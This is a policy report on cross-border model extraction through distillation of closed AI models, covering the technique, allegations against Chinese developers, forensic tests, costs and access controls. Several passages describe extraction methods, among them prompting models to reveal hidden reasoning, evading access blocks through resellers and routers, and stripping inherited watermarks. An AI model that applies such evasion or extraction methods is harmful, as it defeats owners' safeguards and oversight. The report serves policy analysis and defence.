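# Governing AI model extraction across borders: common standards or competing national regimes

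## What model extraction is and why it crosses borders

Model extraction means asking an AI model a very large number of questions and using the answers to build another model with similar abilities, without ever seeing the original model's internal files. Computer scientists have had a formal account of the practice since 2016. It became a dispute between states in 2026, when American developers and then US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named three Chinese developers. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

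### Models, weights and interfaces

A model is a computer program that takes an input, called a prompt, and produces an output such as text, code or an image. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller and more carefully chosen material. One method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, and much of a copier's gain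 from extraction comes from needing less of that labour.

Developers release models in two ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and gives customers access only through a service, either a chat website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The owner may also license a cloud company to serve the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in April, defines a closed model roughly as one whose owner does not share the weights, sets the terms of use, and controls the interface.

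Extraction is a problem for owners of closed models. Nobody needs to extract an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. The owner of a closed model releases only the model's answers, but it sells those answers and cannot withhold them from copiers without first identifying which customers are copiers.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The technique behind most extraction is distillation: training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word has widened over time, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains. In its older sense the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" 90 per cent, "Lyon" 4 per cent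 and "banana" almost nothing. A student that sees all these numbers learns the answer and also learns that Lyon was a more sensible mistake than banana. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the following sum small at each position in the text:

− Σ T(v) log S(v)

Here v runs over all possible next tokens, and T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v.

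A developer distilling its own model has T(v) to hand. An outsider who queries a closed model normally gets only the finished text, and Sokhansanj finds no evidence that the copiers in the present dispute obtained full probabilities. The outsider's sum then shrinks to a single term:

− log S(y)

where y is the token that the teacher actually wrote. The student pays a penalty whenever it thought that token unlikely. Each answer carries less information this way, and a copier can make up for some of the loss with volume.

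A company that wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software might start with thousands of prompts, each containing a broken program and a request to find and fix the fault. Early experiments on language models used much cruder prompts, including random words and passages from Wikipedia, according to the literature review in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026). Copiers now target particular abilities. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which leading US developers share information, lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image handling, and general problem-solving.

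The company then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each one with its answer. The most valuable answers include the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes on its way to a solution, because these give the student more to imitate than the result alone. Partly for this reason, developers usually hide the full chain of thought from customers, and copiers try to get the model to write it out anyway.

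The next step is to filter the raw collection, which contains duplicates, refusals and errors, because a student model learns errors as readily as anything else. Software repair suits distillation because a machine can do most of the checking by running each repaired program against its tests and discarding the ones that fail. For answers in history or law, a human or another model has to judge the quality.

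In the last step, the company fine-tunes its own model on the surviving pairs, using the single-term sum above. It tests the result for weak spots and may go back to the teacher with new prompts. The number of pairs can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* describes Stanford's Alpaca model as an early public demonstration that the approach works. But the company also needs a decent pre-trained model to start from and chips to train it on. Distillation alone cannot push the best models further, because every student needs an existing teacher.

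A copier can also use the teacher model without training the student model to imitate its text. It can have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It can also use the teacher to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Anthropic reports seeing both uses. They make model extraction harder to define, because a rule against copying a model's answers into a training set may miss a company that used the model only to grade its own model's attempts.

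### Permitted distillation, unauthorised distillation and file theft

Security researchers use "model extraction" more broadly than the current policy debate, which concerns copying what a model can do. Tramèr and colleagues formalised the term in 2016 and showed that moderate numbers of queries could reproduce simple models, such as decision trees, with high fidelity. According to the history in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), later researchers copied language classifiers, and in 2024 a team recovered part of the weights of commercial language models through queries alone. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) also counts attempts to extract a model's training data or hidden instructions.

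Much distillation is authorised. A company may shrink its own large model into a cheaper one that runs on a phone, which Anthropic says leading laboratories do routinely, or a developer may distil somebody else's open-weight model under a licence that allows it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used worked reasoning from its R1 model to fine-tune other models, in one case reportedly for about $10,000, excluding the student's pre-training. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), distinguishes authorised distillation from extraction by intent and legitimacy. The computation is much the same in both, so an engineer could not tell from the student's training run alone whether the teacher's owner had agreed to it, and would have to check the terms of use and how the copier got access. A ban on the technique would therefore affect a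 lot of ordinary engineering, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

Stealing a model's files is different from distilling the model. A thief who breaks into the owner's servers, or an employee who walks out with the weights, has the model itself and can run it the same day without any training. Distillation produces an approximation that is good at the abilities the prompts covered and perhaps poor elsewhere. Kiribuchi and colleagues leave file theft by ordinary break-in out of their guide because they consider it a matter for conventional cybersecurity. Lawyers disagree about whether unauthorised distillation, which politicians call theft, is theft in law.

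### A chain through five countries

A copier can open accounts with the model's owner or get access through a cloud company that serves the model, an aggregator that offers many companies' models behind one interface, or a reseller. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and resale services, which US documents call "transfer stations", have grown up to meet the demand. Most of their customers may have nothing to do with extraction. An article in Lawfare says they include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. According to the article, some resellers also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's answers to Chinese model makers, so a developer can train on a closed model's answers without querying the model itself.

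Suppose a company in country A owns a closed model. A cloud company runs it in a data centre in country B. A firm in country C buys access there and resells it to a developer in country D, who collects the model's answers for some months, fine-tunes another model on them and publishes the weights. An insurer in country E downloads them for free to answer its customers' letters. The insurer has never dealt with the company that owns the original model and may not know the company exists.

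| Link | What the local government can do | What country A can do from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A: owner of the model | Order customer identity checks, require export licences, hear the owner's lawsuits | (local) |
| B: cloud data centre | Make the operator keep records, identify customers or close an account | Act on the owner, whose contract binds the operator, or on the operator's parent company if that sits in A |
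| C: reseller | Prosecute fraud, or license or close the business | Blacklist or sanction the firm, or ask C for help |
| D: developer of the student | Inspect the computers and training records, order the developer to stop | Cut off chips and software, freeze property within A's reach |
| E: business using the copy | Restrict or forbid use of the model | Little, unless the business also trades with A |

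The harm and the evidence are in different countries. Country A, home to the injured company, has the strongest motive to act. The cloud operator in B may hold logs of the inputs and outputs, the reseller in C knows who paid, and only D's government can compel access to the training data. But that government has the least reason to use its power, because its own developer gains from the copying. The governments of B and C may find no breach of their own laws.

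A powerful state can try to reach actors elsewhere in the chain with an extraterritorial rule, one that binds conduct or persons outside its territory. One example is the US Commerce Department's Entity List. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo that favours such listings, explains that once the department lists a foreign company, anyone supplying it with items under US export rules needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. The requirement covers re-exports from third countries and even transfers inside the company's own country, so a sale of US-controlled chips between two firms in D can fall under US law. Blocking sanctions instead freeze any property the listed party has in the United States or in the hands of a US person. Both measures make copying more expensive for the developer in D, but neither recovers the student model.

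Once the model is published and the insurer and thousands of others have the file, D's government could not recall it even if it wanted to. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse, and that open release then spreads the unprotected abilities beyond any single government's control. The users may be in any country, including the one where the original was developed. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that US companies are adopting DeepSeek's models because they are so cheap. In that case E and A are the same country, and the government that wants to punish the copying has businesses that benefit from it.

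Real chains often involve fewer countries. For example, the owner and the data centre may both be in the United States, and the reseller and the developer both in China.

### Which conduct is wrongful, and who may act against it

Some distillation is plainly legitimate, so any rule against extraction has to specify which act it prohibits. That act could be training on a model's answers, breaking the owner's terms, lying to get an account, reselling access, or publishing or using the finished copy. The U.S. House of Representatives bill takes a broad approach. It defines unauthorised extraction as an attack if the querying gets round an access control, relies on false credentials, or merely breaks a term that forbids training on outputs. Sokhansanj would aim the law more narrowly at false identities and at efforts to regain access after a cut-off. Distillation is common. Elon Musk testified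 in his case against Sam Altman that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

The choice of definition affects which conduct counts as an attack. A graduate student in A might open an account in her own name, pay the full price, and train a small model on the answers against the owner's terms. She would meet the bill's definition of an attack, though its blacklist and sanctions are for foreigners. On Sokhansanj's approach, she would have broken a contract and probably nothing else. The developer in D might instead buy a reseller's old logs and train on those. A definition based on querying fits that purchase badly because the developer has opened no account and sent no query, even if the student model turns out just as good.

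A model's owner can close accounts and sue, but its contract binds only those who agreed to it, which excludes the insurer in E and perhaps the developer in D. Governments can go further, but may do so only for their own companies. The House bill protects a model only if its owner is a US person, and it treats any foreign copier of such a model as an "entity of concern", so a firm in an allied country could be listed. The bill would not help a French company that catches an American rival extracting its model. That company would have to rely on French or European law and find a way to enforce it in the United States.

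## How extraction is proved and how much it helps the copier

Every rule against model extraction depends on showing that a particular company extracted a particular model and that doing so helped it enough to justify the remedy. The evidence of extraction is fairly strong for several Chinese companies, although nearly all of it comes from the US government or the American companies that complain of copying. There is much weaker evidence that extraction helped enough to justify a remedy, and people who build models disagree about this.

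### What the owners' records show

In its February statement, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company said it had high confidence in each attribution, based on network addresses, request metadata, features of the infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

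DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so this would prove little without the metadata.

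Anthropic described these records but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot count the exchanges themselves or check that a given account belonged to DeepSeek. Secrecy has a practical purpose, because copiers who learned exactly which details gave them away would change those details.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts it at over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account if all the accounts stayed active throughout. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so owners look for coordination between accounts as well as heavy use of any one. SCSP cautions that all these counts are allegations by the provider, that nobody has independently verified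 them, and that they cover different periods.

OpenAI claimed in a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). It had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

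Google's disclosure, published the same day, linked extraction less clearly to China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers "all over the world" but names none of them. In one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, the sender told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google normally shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, and it concluded that the sender wanted the full version in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It had seen no direct attacks on its leading models from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. If Google's experience is typical, a policy that deals only with Chinese developers will miss part of the problem.

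### The US government's accusations

In April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that copying campaigns let foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July he wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. Threats of sanctions followed. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

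In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's government denies the accusations. For each company, the agencies list which American models served as teachers and which skills the company sought. The DeepSeek entry gives no count of requests and does not explain how the agencies connected the traffic to the company.

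Some of the dates in that entry cannot be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve models came out after that.

| Teacher in the DeepSeek entry | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
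| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Later updates could be an innocent explanation. DeepSeek kept updating both models under the same names, with a new R1 in May 2025 and versions of V3 up to V3.2 that December. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, the list of teachers could be accurate and only the end date wrong. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a teacher for M2, which first appeared in October. A later update might explain this too.

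The list for Moonshot is also imprecise. It has 18 entries, but "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" are two names for the same Google model. Another entry, GPT-oss-20b, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its answers without deceiving anyone. The agencies may have compiled the lists from model names in request logs or software settings. None of this clears the companies, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts support part of the case against them. But the advisory does not show which teacher model contributed to which student model, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to restrict a particular model.

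The timeline of the Kimi K3 accusation is also tight. On 24 June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had put Fable 5 under export controls two weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had responded by shutting off access for everyone. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. It could have collected answers before the cut-off or after Anthropic restored the service, but either way it had little time to use them. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that on this timeline Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3. The agencies said two months later that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train it. Both statements can be true if Moonshot gathered a lot of answers and added them late in training, where they changed little.

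### Tracing a student to its teacher

Account records show who sent requests to a model, but not what the sender did with the answers. AI developers also query rivals' models for reasons other than training, such as comparing them with their own. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work. That use may have broken Anthropic's rules on access from China, but it would not by itself put Claude's answers into a training set. The records also would not identify a developer who bought another customer's logs from a reseller. To show that one model was trained on another's answers, an investigator has to examine the trained model.

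Some student models claim to be Claude, which may indicate that they were trained on its answers. Lambert's explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token absorbs clusters of words that recur in its training text, including the teacher's references to itself. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people have pasted many chatbot answers into public forums and articles. A developer who collects web pages will pick up some of them without opening a Claude account.

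A more systematic approach is to compare styles. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), a University of Virginia paper, proposes measuring the linguistic patterns that a student model shares with its suspected teacher. Models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Identifying a student's teacher is harder than identifying a text's author. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa and colleagues found that overlap in words and phrases was an unreliable sign of the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, were more reliable.

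Statistical provenance tests check whether two models agree more often than unrelated models would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, measures how often they produce the same next token, and compares that rate with the suspect's agreement with unrelated models. In trials on over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the models that the test flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derivatives. These were small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and the derivatives had started from the parent's own weights. The test would probably do worse on a model trained only on another model's answers, because the two are less closely related.

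Even a good test produces many false accusations if few of the models it screens were trained on another model's outputs. Suppose an agency screens 200 models, 10 of which were trained on Claude's outputs, with a test that catches 85 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 8 or 9 models that were trained on Claude's outputs and 9 or 10 that were not. A match on style or statistics is therefore better used to check a suspicion that account records have already raised than to search for suspects.

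The teacher's owner can improve the odds by marking its answers in advance. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each position in the text, and the model leans slightly towards green. Readers notice nothing. A student trained on enough of this text picks up some of the same leaning, and the owner can test for it by counting green tokens in what the student writes. If half of all tokens are green at each position, an innocent model should produce about N/2 of them in a text of N tokens. The test statistic is:

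z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

where G is the number of green tokens. For 10,000 tokens with 5,200 green, z is 200 divided by 50, or 4. An innocent model would score that high about once in 30,000 tries, provided that the tokens behave like independent coin tosses, which investigators approximate by discarding repeated phrases.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) found that the mark survives training well. When they could inspect the student's weights, they detected it with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even if only 5 per cent of the training text carried the mark. But Pan and colleagues (2025) removed the inherited mark in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, either by rewriting the teacher's answers before training or by correcting the student's bias towards marked wording as it generated text.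 The second method kept most of what the student had learned.

None of these tests can show how the answers reached the student. If a developer distils an open-weight model that had itself learned from Claude, some of Claude's habits could pass through both steps. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller, less obvious one may work better. Proving that a named company extracted a closed model without permission therefore requires both the owner's account records and evidence from the student. For the companies in the September advisory, the public has descriptions of the records but no published test of the students.

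### What 16 million answers cost

Extraction through the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February statement would have cost $480,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange. That is 32 billion tokens at $15 per million, a typical list price for the output of Anthropic's mid-range models.

The assumed length matters a great deal, because a model that reasons at length or works through a software task can write far more than 2,000 tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter, Interconnects. Resellers' discounts lower the cost, so the last column below takes 80 per cent off, the middle of the range in Lawfare's article on resellers.

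| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at 80% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 | $96,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million | $480,000 |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million | $1.2 million |

These figures price every token as output. Owners charge less for the tokens in a customer's request, so long programming sessions, in which the model rereads large files, would cost less than estimated.

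These sums are only part of the cost of a model. The copier also pays for the base model, the prompts and failed experiments. Lambert points out that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so finding a mixture that works is a research problem. Fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts at each task. Those attempts account for most of the computing cost of that stage, and a teacher's answers cannot replace them.

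DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.6 million, by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but the agencies call it misleading because it omits the true cost of data acquired through distillation. By the same arithmetic as above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost about $4,500 at 2,000 tokens each, or about $56,000 at 25,000, which is little compared with $5.6 million. Most of the teacher models in the advisory's list also did not exist when V3 came out. The agencies may know of much larger volumes from other American models, or they may mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data by itself, which could be far more than it paid for the answers. That spending is the real measure of the benefit, but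 nobody outside the company can calculate it from the public evidence.

### Core or supplement

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The inference has some merit, because a company that builds a platform to keep its requests flowing when a model's owner blocks them must expect the answers to be worth the effort. But the effort shows only that the company valued the data. It might have reached nearly the same result without the data, more slowly or at greater expense.

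Sokhansanj doubts the claim because of Anthropic's own numbers. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet it is among China's strongest developers. If extraction were the main source of strength, one would expect the stronger developers to have made more exchanges. This argument is weakened by the fact that Anthropic could count only the use of Claude that it detected, and that OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of extracting its models too. Sokhansanj concludes only that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, investigate whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it strips away safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would serve a copier just as well.

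Lambert's account is more useful because it distinguishes between stages of training. He thinks a teacher's answers help most when a developer enters a field where it has little data, such as advanced physics problems. Fine-tuning on those answers gives the student a start, and a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows. As developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning, the teacher accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But he puts the volumes from Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens and thinks they could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

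Others play down the benefit but concede that there is one. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, rejects the view that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models, but calls those models' answers a "fantastic" way to get a student model started on reasoning. Interconnected's blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies have rich data from their own products. By contrast, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that extraction helps make China "an even faster follower" and treats it as a strategic weakness for the United States.

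These positions are closer than they sound. A follower that would have caught up anyway can still gain several months, and the practical disagreement is over how many months and how much they matter. Overall performance scores cannot settle this because, as SCSP warns, they cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. SCSP's reading of an index that combines over 50 benchmarks puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. The gap widened in 2025 while, according to the agencies, several extraction campaigns were under way. Extraction may still have helped, since American developers may have sped up and the gap might otherwise have grown further.

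The cleanest evidence would come from training the same student twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. The developers could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result. An outside laboratory could run a smaller version on an open-weight base model, though it would have to guess which answers the copiers used and how they filtered them.

### The delay to GLM-5.5 and the tests of Kimi K3

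A partial test came in late 2026, when American developers' defences improved. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cited two people familiar with the matter who said Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

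This is the most direct public evidence that a Chinese developer depended on answers from American models, and it comes from one anonymous person. It fits the agencies' allegation, summarised by CyberInsider, that by the middle of the year Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as teacher models and taken billions of tokens from them. But the delay that the source attributes partly to safeguards is short, since Z.AI still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The possible slip into 2027 comes from a US rule of 19 November that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, and models that large run late for many reasons. In the same week Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of that size. For Moonshot, at least, losing access to chips seems to be a larger threat than safeguards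 against extraction. Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Tests of finished models show how far the student models still trail. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found a wider gap in hacking skill. In the first of its two tests, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control of the target, meaning they could run any code on it, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in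 none.

The second test was an attack on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps from first entry to complete success and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, the best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached 11. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-protected company. The institutes called their findings preliminary and based their overall estimate of K3's skill on the browser test alone.

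The results leave the cause of the gap open. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain it. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, but the public versions keep them on. A copier that asked a public model to write an attack would often get a refusal, so its student would learn little about attacks. Yet K3 might score the same if Moonshot had never extracted anything and had simply spent less on training in this field. K3's own safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks. This is consistent with Anthropic's warning that copies lose the original's protections, but a developer that had copied nothing could also choose to release a model with weak safeguards.

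## Access terms, customer checks and common technical standards

The owner of a closed model can act against extraction without waiting for a court or a government. It can forbid extraction in its terms of use, turn away customers from certain countries, check who its customers are and cut off the ones it suspects. These measures protect only the company's own service, and a copier who loses one supplier can try another. They also cost money. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) put the cost of Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A company that bears this cost when its rivals do not has an interest in a common standard, but developers disagree about whether training on a model's answers is wrong.

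### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", including a competing AI model, from reselling access without approval, and from helping anyone else do either. The clause covers much more than extraction. A small firm that used Claude to write a document-search tool could be in breach if Anthropic sold a similar one, even if the firm never trained a model. OpenAI and Google have narrower clauses, which forbid customers from developing competing models. Whether a court would enforce any of these clauses varies by country.

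DeepSeek, by contrast, announced when it released R1 in January 2025 that customers could use answers from its paid service for fine-tuning and distillation. The French developer Mistral forbade training on its answers when it opened its paid service in December 2023, but dropped the clause within days after developers complained. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models, and a developer that gives away a model's weights gains little by restricting use of its answers.

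The American companies also exclude whole countries. Antipov (2026) notes in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that Anthropic sells only in places on a published list, which leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, and Google does not offer its Gemini API there. DeepSeek sells to Americans, so an American company can lawfully distil its models, but a Chinese company cannot open an account with Anthropic.

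### The ownership test

Companies can easily get round a location rule by setting up a subsidiary abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including those more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use distillation to advance their own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* described the rule as the first of its kind from a major US AI company.

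The word "indirectly" can be read in two ways. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in the Netherlands. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36 per cent of the Dutch firm, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Dutch firm, so the ban would apply if control were traced through each company. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, though its emphasis on control favours the second reading. A joint venture with exactly half its shares under Chinese ownership would not exceed the ownership threshold but could still be banned under the general test of control.

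Anthropic published a revised usage policy in October 2026, effective 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. The ban on people who work for Russian companies, even in other countries, dates from 2025, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out after Russian media reported it as new. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the restriction on Russian-controlled organisations covers the chat website, the API and access through cloud platforms.

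OpenAI has instead focused on intermediaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 the company has required third-party services to get its approval before giving users direct access to its models. This rule could cover a reseller with no Chinese owners, which an ownership test could not, but it does not cover a Chinese-owned firm that buys access directly for its own use. A company would need both rules to close both routes.

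### From sign-up to monitoring

Access terms deter only customers who tell the truth about themselves, so the model's owner also has to check who its customers are. Opening an account normally takes an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, which prove little about identity. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

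Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for verification in "a few use cases", for example when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. A private customer has to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when reviewing an appeal. Customers who fail can try again several times and then write to Anthropic for help. OpenAI also asks some users for a government identity document, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions.

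Anthropic's list of documents does not include ownership records. Anthropic can use a registration number to look up the Dutch firm in a public register, but many registers show only the immediate shareholder, which in this case is the holding company in Singapore. Anthropic may use other sources to trace owners. Banks in the United States and Europe usually have to ask a corporate customer which individuals own about a quarter or more of it. If AI companies did the same, the ownership test would be easier to apply, but every small business that wants an API key would have more paperwork.

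When customers buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the information needed to detect extraction is split between two companies. The cloud company hosts the model and bills the customer, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic generally has no access to what these customers ask or what the model answers. The cloud company therefore knows who the customer is, but Anthropic is better placed to recognise a pattern of extraction. Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls "Covered Models", whose requests and answers it may keep and review even on a cloud platform and even if it has promised a customer not to store any data. This gives Anthropic much of the information it would otherwise lack, but a hospital or a law firm may have chosen the cloud service to keep its data away from the developer.

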